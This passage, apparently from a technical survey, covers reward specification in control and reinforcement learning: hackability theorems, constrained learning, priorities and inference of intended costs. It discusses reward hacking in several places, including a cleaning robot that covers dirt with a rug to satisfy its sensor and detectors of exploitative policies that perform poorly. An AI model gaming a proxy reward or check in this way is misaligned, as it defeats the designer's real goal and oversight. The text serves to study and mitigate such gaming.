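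This impossibility does not hold for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects an earlier condition and shows that a finite set always allows an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the intended one, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, a written reward can only keep the intended order, reverse it or score the two equally, and none of these gives a useful simplification. Even when a safe simplification exists, the designer's own reward may not be one. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility for learned world models, like the imitation of Doom, and finds that restricting the policies to a finite set does not restore the guarantee there.

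The theorem rules out a proof of safety for nearly every written reward, but it does not predict which rewards will cause problems. The definition of hackability counts any disagreement between the written and intended rewards, however small, so it includes the cart's misweighted costs, although the worst of them raised the intended cost by only 13%. It also counts policies that are good under the intended reward and bad under the written one, which a learner maximising the written reward is unlikely to find. The paper acknowledges both points and adds that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

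### What an omitted requirement can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad the result can get if the written objective leaves something out. In their model, a designer wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but a constraint limits how much of them the world can contain. The written objective covers only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as possible.

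"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the written objective includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), where the four attributes total 16. As it moves resources to the first two, the total rises to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), so the written objective appears to be working. The total then falls to 14.1 at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where the written objective is highest.

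The loss is modest here because the omitted attributes stop at zero. A negative value would use up the limit just as a positive one does. The theorem concerns a harsher world, in which lowering an omitted attribute always frees some resource for the others. Suppose two attributes a and b must satisfy a + eᵃ + b + eᵇ ≤ 2, and the designer wants a high a + b but writes down only a. From a start at a = b = 0, the result depends on how far b can fall:

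| Lowest possible b | Final a | Intended total, a + b |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| −10 | 2.27 | −7.7 |
| −100 | 4.58 | −95.4 |

The robot keeps trading b for a, even though each further gain in a requires a larger sacrifice of b, because the written objective gives b no value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of intended utility, however low, the robot ends below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute typically satisfy this condition.

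Each premise is open to objection when applied to a robot. The first premise is that the attributes compete. In Riverraid, survival and the game's score mostly rose together, so a policy trained on survival also improved the score. Competition is more plausible once a policy has used up the easy improvements, which may be why the intended reward often rises before it falls.

Another premise is that omitted attributes can fall very far. A robot arm has limited torque and reach, which also limits the damage from omitting an effort term. The cart's one-step jump raised the intended cost by 24%. But the limit may be too high to be reassuring when the damage includes harm to people or the loss of the robot.

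The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues to the end. Real training stops after a fixed time, often at a poor policy, as in the gridworld with a pit reward of +5. But experiments by Pan and colleagues with networks of different sizes suggest that stronger learners come closer to meeting this assumption.

The final premise is that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what a designer can gain by updating it. She can measure how much each attribute adds to the intended utility per unit of resource, and write an objective for those that add the most. In the recommendation example, those are revenue and engagement at first. If she repeats this often enough and the system never wastes resources, every step improves the intended total until all four attributes reach 5, where she stops. If the system can waste resources, the best guaranteed result comes from switching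 it off immediately. Another remedy is to require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but this is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Both theorems suggest limiting the optimisation. One way is to keep the learned policy close to one that already behaves acceptably, such as typical human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to such a trusted policy. The written reward must correlate with the intended reward over the states and inputs that the trusted policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the written reward earns less intended reward than the trusted policy does. Small disagreements between the rewards therefore no longer count as hacking unless they leave the designer worse off than the trusted policy would.

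The distance between the policies matters because the correlation holds only where the trusted policy goes. Let μ₀ and μ be the shares of time, discounted as usual, that the trusted policy and the new policy spend on each combination of state and input. Their *chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = the sum over x and u of μ(x, u)²/μ₀(x, u) − 1.

χ² is zero if the shares are equal and large if the new policy spends much of its time where the trusted policy rarely goes. If a share rises from 1% to 50%, χ² is at least 24.

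Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower bound on the improvement. Let r be the correlation, and let g be the improvement in average written reward. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the trusted policy, then

improvement in intended reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The first term is the part of the gain that the correlation carries over. The second is the most that the unexplained part of the intended reward could lose, given how far the policy has moved. For r = 0.8 and g = 1, the bound is as follows:

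| Divergence χ² | Guaranteed change in intended reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 |
| 2 | +0.2 |
| 2.78 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.4 |

Rearranging the formula shows that the bound guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below g²/(1 − r²). For g = 1 and r = 0.5, this limit drops to 1.33, so a weakly correlated reward justifies only a small departure from the trusted policy. Beyond the limit, the new policy may still be better, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

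*Correlated Proxies* introduces occupancy-regularised policy optimisation, which subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the written reward during training. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the lower bound, which is the policy's result under the worst intended reward that fits the assumed correlation. A second version of their method assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. This version suits a designer who trusts her choice of terms but is unsure how to weight them, and it also shows which weights would hurt the policy most.

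Both versions had better worst-case results than the earlier method across five environments. This is partly expected, since both optimise the worst case. Liu and colleagues also report higher average reward and less variation over a wide range of correlations, which is a more independent test.

An easier way to limit the change is to compare the two policies' control inputs at each state, as developers commonly do when training language models. But small differences in input can lead to very different states. If a trusted driver has a 0.01% chance of leaving the road at each step and a learned policy has a 1% chance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their choices is only about 0.04 per step. But over 100 steps, the trusted driver leaves the road in about 1% of runs and the learned policy in about 63%.

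Comparing inputs was also an unreliable way to detect exploitation after training. Pan and colleagues built three detectors that measured how much a policy's inputs differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it rated a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. On five tasks the scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. For the merge with average velocity, the two detectors that averaged the differences over a run scored 53% and 55%.

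The bound based on visits covers only policies that stay within the states and inputs that the trusted policy visits, because the correlation gives no information about the rest. If a car's trusted policy always merges, this restriction would keep the car from learning to wait on the ramp forever, but also from learning a better manoeuvre that the trusted policy never tries. The designer also has to assume a value for r, since measuring it would require the intended reward.

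The approach also needs a trusted policy that is good enough to stay close to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses cases where the only available policy is mediocre, and uses it for comparison instead. The method trains a second policy on the written reward, has an evaluator compare runs from both policies, and learns a correction to the reward from the evaluator's preferences. The correction mainly lowers the reward for steps that the written reward overrated. On the benchmarks of Pan and colleagues, the method matched or beat methods that learned a whole reward from preferences, and it needed substantially fewer preferences. These came from a simulated evaluator that used the intended reward, so the results do not show how well the method would work with people.

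## Which requirements should not be written as cost terms?

A weighted sum of running costs suits a requirement if the controller can judge it from the current state and input, and if the designer would give up a little of it for enough of something else. Many requirements fail one of these tests. "Visit A, then B" fails the first because it depends on the past. A motor's torque limit fails the second because it applies no matter how much the robot would gain by exceeding it. Balance also fails the second if the designer wants it to come before every other task. Changing the weights does not fix these problems, but other formulations often do.

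### Adding memory to the state

A penalty on jerky inputs, (u(t) − u(t−1))², depends on the previous input, which is not part of the brick's state. Bellman's recursion therefore cannot use it directly. The remedy is *state augmentation*: the designer adds a variable p that stores the previous input,

p(t+1) = u(t), with running cost (u − p)².

The cost again depends only on the current state and input, but the state is larger. On a grid with ten values per variable, the brick's 100 cells become 1,000. A learned policy needs the same memory. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) penalises the change in a walking robot's joint targets and the change in that change. The network receives its last two outputs as part of its input.

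A requirement to visit A and then B needs less memory, only one bit. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, with A at the left end and B at the right. A policy that depends only on position has to choose the same direction at a given point before and after the visit to A, so it cannot do the task. The designer adds a bit m, which changes from 0 to 1 when the robot reaches A, and assigns a cost of 1 to each step until the robot reaches B with m = 1.

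*Reward machines* extend this to longer sequences. A reward machine is a small diagram of memory states, in which events such as reaching A move the system between states and determine the reward. In the mining example of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent finds gold or platinum but receives its reward only at the marketplace, so the machine has to record which metal the agent found. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), these diagrams cannot express a reward that depends on how often the agent has visited a state, because a finite diagram cannot count without limit.

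A worst-case cost, such as the largest impact during a run, needs a running maximum h. It starts at 0, and at each step the controller pays only the amount by which the new cost c exceeds it:

charge = max(0, c − h), then h becomes max(h, c).

| Step | Cost c | Largest cost so far, h | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The charges add up to 7, the largest cost. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to any function of the per-step rewards. At each step, the learner receives the change in the function's value, and the extra state holds the information needed to compute that change. A minimum or a product needs one number, while the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation needs three. In the worst case, the learner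 has to store every past reward.

The controller also needs h to choose well. Suppose the first step costs 1 or 3 at random. At the second step, the robot can take a safe action that costs 2 or a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 4 otherwise. If the first step cost 1, the gamble is better, because the average maximum is 1.3 with the gamble and 2 with the safe action. If the first step cost 3, the safe action is better, because the average maximum is 3.1 with the gamble and 3 with the safe action. Nägele and colleagues use a similar two-step problem, on which earlier methods fail because they leave out the extra variable.

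They also trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft in random wind without reaching a high speed. Penalizing the top speed gave a consistently better trade-off between top speed and landing reward than penalizing the squared speed at every step. But a more exact objective did not always help. When they trained trading policies on the exact ratio of mean return to its standard deviation, the ratio rose from 10.5 to 13.3 in the training years, but in the test years it was 0.51, compared with 0.53 for policies trained on the usual approximation.

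Augmentation can also turn a running cost into a terminal cost. The designer adds a variable z that accumulates the running cost, then uses z's final value as the terminal cost. *Convexity and strict convexity for compositional neural networks in high-dimensional optimal control* (Grüne, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a reformulation of this kind to extend a theorem about terminal costs. If z holds the energy used so far, the controller can also use it to keep every run within the battery's capacity.

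### Tasks that no additive cost describes

Some tasks have no suitable cost without extra memory. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove this for rewards that depend only on the current state, input and next state. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No such reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

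In a smaller example, a robot passes through two rooms and must switch on the light in exactly one of them. Switching the light on costs a₁ in the first room and b₁ in the second, and leaving it off costs a₀ and b₀. The acceptable policies cost a₁ + b₀ and a₀ + b₁, and the unacceptable ones cost a₁ + b₁ and a₀ + b₀. Each pair has the same total, so no choice of costs makes both acceptable policies cost less than both unacceptable ones. A memory bit that records whether the robot switched on the first light solves the problem, because the costs in the second room can then depend on it.

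This limitation matters only if the designer wants to allow both acceptable policies. If she only wants the robot to do the task, she can make one of them optimal, for example by penalizing darkness in the first room and light in the second.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, known environment or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

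Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences an additive reward can represent. They consider preferences between lotteries over whole histories and show that five conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- *Completeness*: the designer can compare any two lotteries, even if she is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
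- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of C replaces part of each.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal indifference*: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a fixed discount factor for that step.

If only the last condition fails, every history still has a utility, and the designer can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility. This reward may depend on the whole history, so computing it may require memory. If any of the other four conditions fails, adding memory does not solve the problem.

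A limit on an average violates independence. Suppose the average damage must not exceed 0.5. Plan A costs 5 and does no damage, while plan B costs 1 and does damage of 1, so only A is acceptable. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the chosen plan or a third one, which costs 3 and does no damage. Choosing A gives an average cost of 4. Choosing B gives an average cost of 2 and average damage of 0.5, which the limit allows, so B is now better. An additive cost cannot reproduce this reversal, because the coin toss halves the difference between the two plans' totals without changing its sign.

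Penalties on variance are harder to classify. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example in which the best policy depends on an earlier random reward, and say that enlarging the state resolves it. Memory lets the controller carry out that policy, but the preference still violates independence. If the score is the mean minus ten times the variance, a certain 1 beats a certain 0. Independence then requires a coin toss between 1 and 0 to beat a certain 0 as well, but the toss scores −2 and a certain 0 scores 0.

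### Penalties, multipliers and barriers

Suppose a controller should minimise (x − 2)² subject to the hard limit x ≤ 1. The optimum is x = 1. A designer who can use only cost terms must replace the limit with a penalty that applies only when x > 1, either w(x − 1)² or w(x − 1). The table shows the value of x that minimises the total cost under each penalty.

| Weight w | Quadratic penalty | Linear penalty |
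|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 |

The quadratic penalty always leaves a violation of 1/(1 + w), because its slope is zero at the limit and a very small excess adds almost nothing to the total cost. The linear penalty has slope w as soon as x exceeds 1. The original cost falls at a rate of 2 at x = 1, so a linear penalty with w of at least 2 enforces the limit exactly.

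The linear penalty has a kink at the limit, so the planner of Erez and colleagues, which requires twice-differentiable cost terms, could not use it without smoothing. The required weight also depends on the task. If the target moves from 2 to 4, the original cost falls at a rate of 6 at the limit, so a weight of 2 is too small and x settles at 3.

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight that the solver finds for itself. The solver minimises

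(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1)

for the current λ, raises λ if the result exceeds the limit, lowers it if there is room to spare, and never lets it fall below zero. Here the minimum is at x = 2 − λ/2. If the solver starts from λ = 0 and each time adds the excess x − 1, then λ takes the values 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and approaches 2, while x falls from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and approaches 1. If the target moves to 4, the same procedure leads to λ = 6. The designer specifies only the limit.

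The procedure still requires choosing how fast λ changes. If the solver adds four times the excess to λ, λ alternates between 0 and 4 and x between 2 and 0, without converging. Kim and colleagues report that multiplier methods in reinforcement learning are similarly sensitive to their settings and often make training unstable.

A *barrier* keeps the solver inside the limit from the start. It adds −μ log(1 − x) to the cost, which grows without bound as x approaches 1. The solution is 0.63 with μ = 1, 0.95 with μ = 0.1, and 0.995 with μ = 0.01, so it stays slightly below the limit and moves closer as μ shrinks. The solver must also start below the limit, because the logarithm is undefined for x ≥ 1.

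### Constraints on learned policies

A *constrained Markov decision process* applies the same idea to policies. The learner minimises one average total cost while keeping others within limits:

minimise J(π) subject to J₁(π) ≤ d₁, J₂(π) ≤ d₂, and so on.

Kim and colleagues used this form to train seven simulated legged robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Their reward has three terms, for following the commanded velocity, keeping torque low and keeping inputs smooth. They wrote another 11 requirements as constraints. Some limit how often something happens, such as a joint leaving its range or the body touching the ground, and others limit an average, such as the average speed at which a foot slips. The learning algorithm used a barrier for each constraint.

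The table compares the limits with the highest value among the seven simulated robots, and with about 25 minutes of outdoor data from the real robot Raibo. The joint values are averages over all the joints.

| Undesired event | Limit | Highest in simulation | Raibo outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle out of range | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Joint velocity out of range | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Joint torque out of range | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
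| Contact other than with the feet | 2.5% | 0.8% | not reported |
| Foot contact at the wrong time | 25% | 17% | not reported |

The limits still held when Kim and colleagues doubled the weight on torque or on smoothness. They also made a robot bound instead of trot, or crawl under an obstacle, by changing only the constraints.

The engineers retuned only one of the three reward weights for each robot, the one on torque. But its hand-tuned part ranged from 0.001 to 0.03, and the weight was also adjusted automatically for the robot's mass. They also adapted several limits to each robot's size, and set the two-legged robot's hip range after watching videos of it walking. The three reward terms and 11 constraints make 14 requirements, as many as there are terms in the longest earlier reward they cite. Using constraints let the engineers express most of the requirements in physical units, but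 didn't reduce their number.

A limit on an average still permits individual violations. Under the 2.5% limit, one of Raibo's 12 joints could be out of range 30% of the time if the others never were. An average over runs can also meet its limit while half the runs do the full damage, as in the earlier coin toss between extreme policies. To limit the damage in every run, the designer can store the damage so far in the state and forbid inputs that would push it past the limit. If the environment is random, every input may risk exceeding the limit.

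### A penalty in place of a constraint

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests constraints as a way to reduce reward exploitation. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid is meant to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that look clean, so covering dirt with a rug scores as well as vacuuming it up. After 500 training runs on this reward, the robot covered two pieces and delivered none.

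Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward whenever the robot covered dirt or finished a run still carrying some. After 800 runs, it covered nothing and delivered two pieces. The subtraction is a fixed penalty rather than a hard limit, although the study calls it constrained learning. Osei also changed the training data, drawing half of each batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's despite the penalty.

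The study reports that the final policy never abandoned dirt, but its totals include one penalty and no covering, so the robot must have finished the run still carrying a piece. This may be partly because the network has no memory. The penalty for carrying dirt applies only at step 40, but the network's input does not include the time, only the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt. The robot therefore cannot tell when it is too late to pick up another piece.

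Osei also proves that the sensor's total gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events. A hard cap on those events would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any given sensor score, but the experiments did not test such a cap. The proof requires each piece of dirt that the sensor stops seeing to have exactly one of three fates (covered, delivered or abandoned). Osei does not expect the proof to carry over automatically to other tasks. The evidence comes from a single grid layout.

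### Strict priorities

*Hierarchical optimisation* ranks the tasks instead of weighting them. The solver first minimises the error of the top task. It then minimises the error of each lower task in turn, considering only solutions that leave the errors of all higher tasks unchanged.

Suppose two joints move a robot's hand along a line, and the hand's speed is the sum of the joint speeds, u₁ + u₂. The top task is a hand speed of 1, and the lower task is to keep u₁² + u₂² small. Every solution of the top task has the form (1 − z, z), so the lower task can affect only z. The sum of squares is smallest at z = 0.5, and the hand still moves at exactly 1. If another task above the lower one also fixed u₁, z would be fixed too, and the lower task would have no effect.

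A designer could try to get the same result by minimising W(u₁ + u₂ − 1)² + u₁² + u₂² with a very large weight W:

| Weight W | Hand speed | Steepest curvature relative to flattest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.952 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 2,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999995 | 2,000,001 |

The hand speed never quite reaches 1, and the problem gets harder to solve as W grows. A planner that follows the slope has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it progresses very slowly in the flattest one. At a weight of 100,000,000, rounding can also remove the lower task from the calculation, because 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000 in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural network training. Each further level of priority needs another large factor, so the weights grow quickly.

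A strict priority violates the continuity condition of Bowling and colleagues. Suppose avoiding falls comes first and speed second. A slow walk without a fall is then better than a fall but worse than a fast walk without one. Continuity requires some lottery between the fast walk and the fall to be exactly as good as the slow walk. No lottery does this, because any chance of a fall makes it worse than the slow walk, and no chance of a fall makes it better. With any finite weight on falls, a small enough increase in the risk of falling is worth accepting for a faster walk.

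A designer may want to trade one requirement against another. If a car had to minimise the probability of a collision before anything else, it would stay parked, since every trip carries some risk. A strict priority also allows any loss on a lower-priority task for the slightest gain on a higher-priority one, so small errors in a model or sensor can determine the robot's behaviour. The designer can treat the higher-priority task as complete once its error is within a tolerance, but then has to choose the tolerance.

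Priorities are useful when limits conflict. After a hard push, a robot may have no input that satisfies all of them, and a solver that treats them as absolute returns no plan. If the top priority is instead to minimise the total violation, the solver always returns a plan, which obeys every limit whenever possible. A linear penalty with a large enough weight behaves similarly. Kim and colleagues needed such a fallback because their untrained policies broke the limits from the start. Their algorithm moves each broken limit to just above the policy's current level and tightens it as the policy improves. If no policy can meet the original limit, training ends with the policy still above it, so an engineer has to check the final values.

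### Choosing the limits

A constraint replaces the weight with a threshold, which the designer also has to choose. The choice is easy when the threshold comes from a motor's data sheet, or when the designer knows that a foot should clear the ground by 10 centimetres. However, Kim and colleagues chose limits for unwanted body velocity and foot slip after looking at training logs, which is again trial and error.

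The multiplier measures how sensitive the lowest cost is to a threshold. In the example with x ≤ 1, λ = 2 means that tightening the limit by 0.1 should raise the lowest cost by about 0.2, and the exact increase is 0.21. A multiplier of zero means that the limit has no effect at the solution. A designer can therefore focus on the thresholds with large multipliers, after converting the multipliers to comparable units.

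Learning algorithms may also fail to meet a well-chosen threshold. When Kim and colleagues made the barrier ten times weaker, unwanted body velocity averaged 0.45, above its limit of 0.35. With a barrier ten times stronger than the original, it averaged 0.24. A constraint also does little to improve behavior once the threshold is met, so a quantity that should be as low as possible, such as energy use, usually belongs in the cost.

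The constraint may also measure the wrong thing, and a learned policy can exploit that as it exploits a faulty reward. Osei's penalty covers the two exploits possible in the grid. If the robot could also push dirt into a corner that the sensor does not cover, the penalty would not apply, and the designer would have to notice this behavior before she could forbid it.

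## Can the intended objective be inferred from people?

A designer who cannot write down everything she wants may still be able to recognise or demonstrate good behaviour. Inference methods use her judgements or demonstrations to estimate the cost function she has in mind.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse optimal control* is the problem of finding the costs that would make a given policy optimal. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed this problem as finding "all performance indices for which this control law is optimal", where a performance index is a total cost and a control law is a policy. He analysed it for linear systems with one input, a fixed linear policy and quadratic costs.

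The cart from the first section is a small case of this problem. Suppose an observer sees a person remove a fraction K of the remaining distance at each step. Rearranging the earlier formulas gives

q/r = K²/(1 − K).

If K is 0.5, the effort weight r is twice the distance weight q. The observer can't tell whether q and r are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. This matters only when someone adds a third term, because its weight has to be set relative to the other two.

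If K is 1.2, the cart overshoots the target at each step but still converges on it. The formula then gives a negative ratio, so no cost of this form explains the behaviour. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may include a product of state and input, every linear system with memoryless linear feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost. For the overshooting cart, one such cost is (u + 1.2x)², which is zero whenever the person follows her observed policy, u = −1.2x. A cost built the same way would make a policy that drives the cart away from the target optimal too, so finding a cost in this family that fits the behaviour doesn't reveal what the person wants.

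Costs that explain the same behaviour can also predict different behaviour when conditions change. Removing half the distance per step is optimal for both 0.5x² + u² and (u + 0.5x)². If the motor weakens so that an input of u moves the cart by only u/2, the best policy removes about 30% of the distance per step under the first cost and 25% under the second.

### Choosing among the costs that fit

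*Feature matching* avoids part of the problem by letting a robot do as well as a person without knowing how she weights the cost terms. The total cost is a weighted sum, so a robot that matches her total on every term also matches her total cost, whatever the weights are.

Several behaviours may match, however. Suppose the available runs take 0, 1 or 2 units of effort, and the person averages 0.5. A robot could match her by splitting its runs evenly between 0 and 1, or by choosing 0 three quarters of the time and 2 otherwise. The *maximum entropy* method, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to this problem in 2008, chooses the most spread-out distribution that matches. It has the form

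probability of a run ∝ exp(−(w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + …)),

where Cᵢ is the run's total for term i. In the example, the probabilities are 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%, and the weight on effort is 0.83. The scale of the weights now has a meaning, since a person who chose the easiest run more consistently would get a larger weight. But this comes from an assumption about people, namely that they depart from the optimum at random and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

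### Treating the written reward as evidence

A written reward is also evidence about what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that she chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. The reward gives little evidence about what she wants in other environments. For example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward does not account for the lava that the robot later encounters.

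The method first computes what the robot would do in the training environment under the written cost. It then considers many candidates for the intended cost and asks how likely the designer would have been to write what she did if each candidate were true:

P(written cost | intended cost) ∝ exp(−β · C),

where C is the intended cost of the behaviour that the written cost produces, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a posterior, a probability for each candidate.

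Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Dirt costs 1 per cell, and the written cost sends the robot over the dirt. For simplicity, assume that the designer could only have written a cost leading to one route or the other, that β is 0.5, and that two intended costs for grass are equally likely beforehand.

| Intended cost of grass, per cell | Cost of dirt route | Cost of grass route | Chance that she writes a cost leading to dirt | Posterior |
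|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The robot becomes fairly confident that she dislikes grass. It learns nothing about lava, even if she explicitly gave lava a weight of zero. Neither route crosses lava, so every possible lava cost is equally consistent with the written cost.

Minimising the average cost would ignore this uncertainty, since it is the same as planning with the average weights. If lava is equally likely to cost 10 or −10, its average cost is zero and the robot drives straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample candidate weights from the posterior and plan for the worst of them.

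They compared two versions of this rule. One picks a single worst candidate for the whole run, so the cost is no longer a sum over steps. The other picks a new worst candidate at each step, which keeps the cost additive. The second was substantially more robust, probably because it needs only one sampled candidate that penalizes lava, while the first needs a single candidate that penalizes every dangerous terrain. Unlike ordinary planning, worst-case planning also depends on where the zero of the reward is set. Measuring rewards relative to average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

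The experiments used grid maps. The training map had 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered it under four conditions:

- The robot had an indicator for lava, but the training map contained none.
- Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one of them.
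- The robot had no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements per cell, and the designer's reward came from a linear fit to samples of the three known terrains.
- The robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used that classification.

Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The third condition gave nearly the same results as the first two, but the fourth was much harder for every method. The drawback is excessive caution, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

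### Are designers nearly optimal where they test?

In the first two conditions of these experiments, the program picked the written reward at random, and in the other two the researchers set it. The experiments therefore do not test whether real designers choose rewards well for the environments they consider.

Other studies suggest that it is often wrong to assume that a written reward produces good behaviour in the environment it was written for. In the study by Booth and colleagues, experts could train agents to check their rewards, yet 17% submitted a wrong one even for the easier layout. In the Moon-landing study of Muslimani and colleagues, even the group with the alignment score had a far lower average landing success rate than the simulator's default reward, which achieved 100%. That test was harsh, because participants could not see how a policy trained on their weights would behave.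 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also say that the assumption fails in their benchmarks, where the written reward produces very poor behaviour.

When the assumption fails, the method can make the robot confident in a mistake. If the designer in the example is actually happy with grass and wrote the wrong cost by accident, the robot still infers with probability 0.78 that she dislikes it. Raising β from 0.5 to 2 increases this probability to 0.98. Lowering β makes the robot less sure of everything, including what she got right, and doesn't correct a systematic error such as treating rewards as grades for situations. Inverse reward design protects much better against environments the designer overlooked than against errors in those she considered.

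### Asking about informative environments

The robot can also ask the designer about whatever the written reward leaves open, instead of avoiding it. He and Dragan's software keeps a posterior like the one above and looks for the environment where the designer's next reward would reduce uncertainty most. In the grass example, a map with a shortcut through lava would separate the candidate rewards because the best route differs between them, while another map without lava would provide no information about it. The designer then revises her reward to work either in all the environments so far or only in the new one, which may be easier.

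They tested the software on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six terms, and the starting positions gave about 274,000 possible development environments. The software chose each new environment by comparing 64 random candidates, which took four minutes.

The study with people involved 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution. They had ten minutes to get to know the terms and then designed rewards over four rounds. The next environment was the most informative one, the most crowded one or a random one. With three random seeds for each method, this gave 36 designs. He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation in new environments:

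- driving too fast;
- driving too slowly or backwards;
- harsh steering or acceleration;
- hitting a car;
- hitting an obstacle;
- leaving the road;
- entering the wrong lane.

Rewards designed with the informative environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also judged that the car behaved worse in those environments than in the crowded ones, which suggests that the software was finding real weaknesses. Some of the failures they rated worst, including narrowly missing another car, broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would not have found them.

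The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few designs. He and Dragan also found an advantage with simulated designers, but those designers made the kind of errors the method assumes. In practice, the method needs a simulator whose environments cover what the robot will encounter, and a designer who can write a good reward for each environment she sees.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

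Comparing two runs is easier than writing a reward or demonstrating the task, but each comparison provides less information. Suppose a person prefers a cart that removes half the remaining distance at each step over one that jumps to the target. Given the totals from the first section, this preference implies only that q/r is below 2. If she also prefers removing 0.618 of the distance to removing half, q/r must be above 0.70. The two answers together place q/r between 0.70 and 2, whereas a perfect demonstration would have given the exact ratio.

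A written reward can supply much of what the comparisons leave open, which is why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair it instead of starting afresh. Their correction g is the output of a neural network that receives the state, the input and the next state. The method fits g to comparisons of the current policy with a reference policy, assuming that

P(run 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))),

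where R₁ and R₂ are the corrected total rewards. Two further penalties keep g small where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, and on the preferred run where it does not. This is why the correction mainly lowers rewards.

A choice between four exits, adapted from their examples, shows why this helps and where it can fail. The reference policy always takes exit B.

| Exit | Written reward | Intended reward |
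|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 12 |

The trained policy first takes exit A, but the evaluator prefers B. Raising B's reward above 10 would correct the ranking, but the robot would then take B. Lowering A's reward below 2 instead makes the robot take C, which is better than B. The evaluator now prefers the trained policy to B, which matches the corrected reward, so learning stops. The robot never tries D because its written reward is too low.

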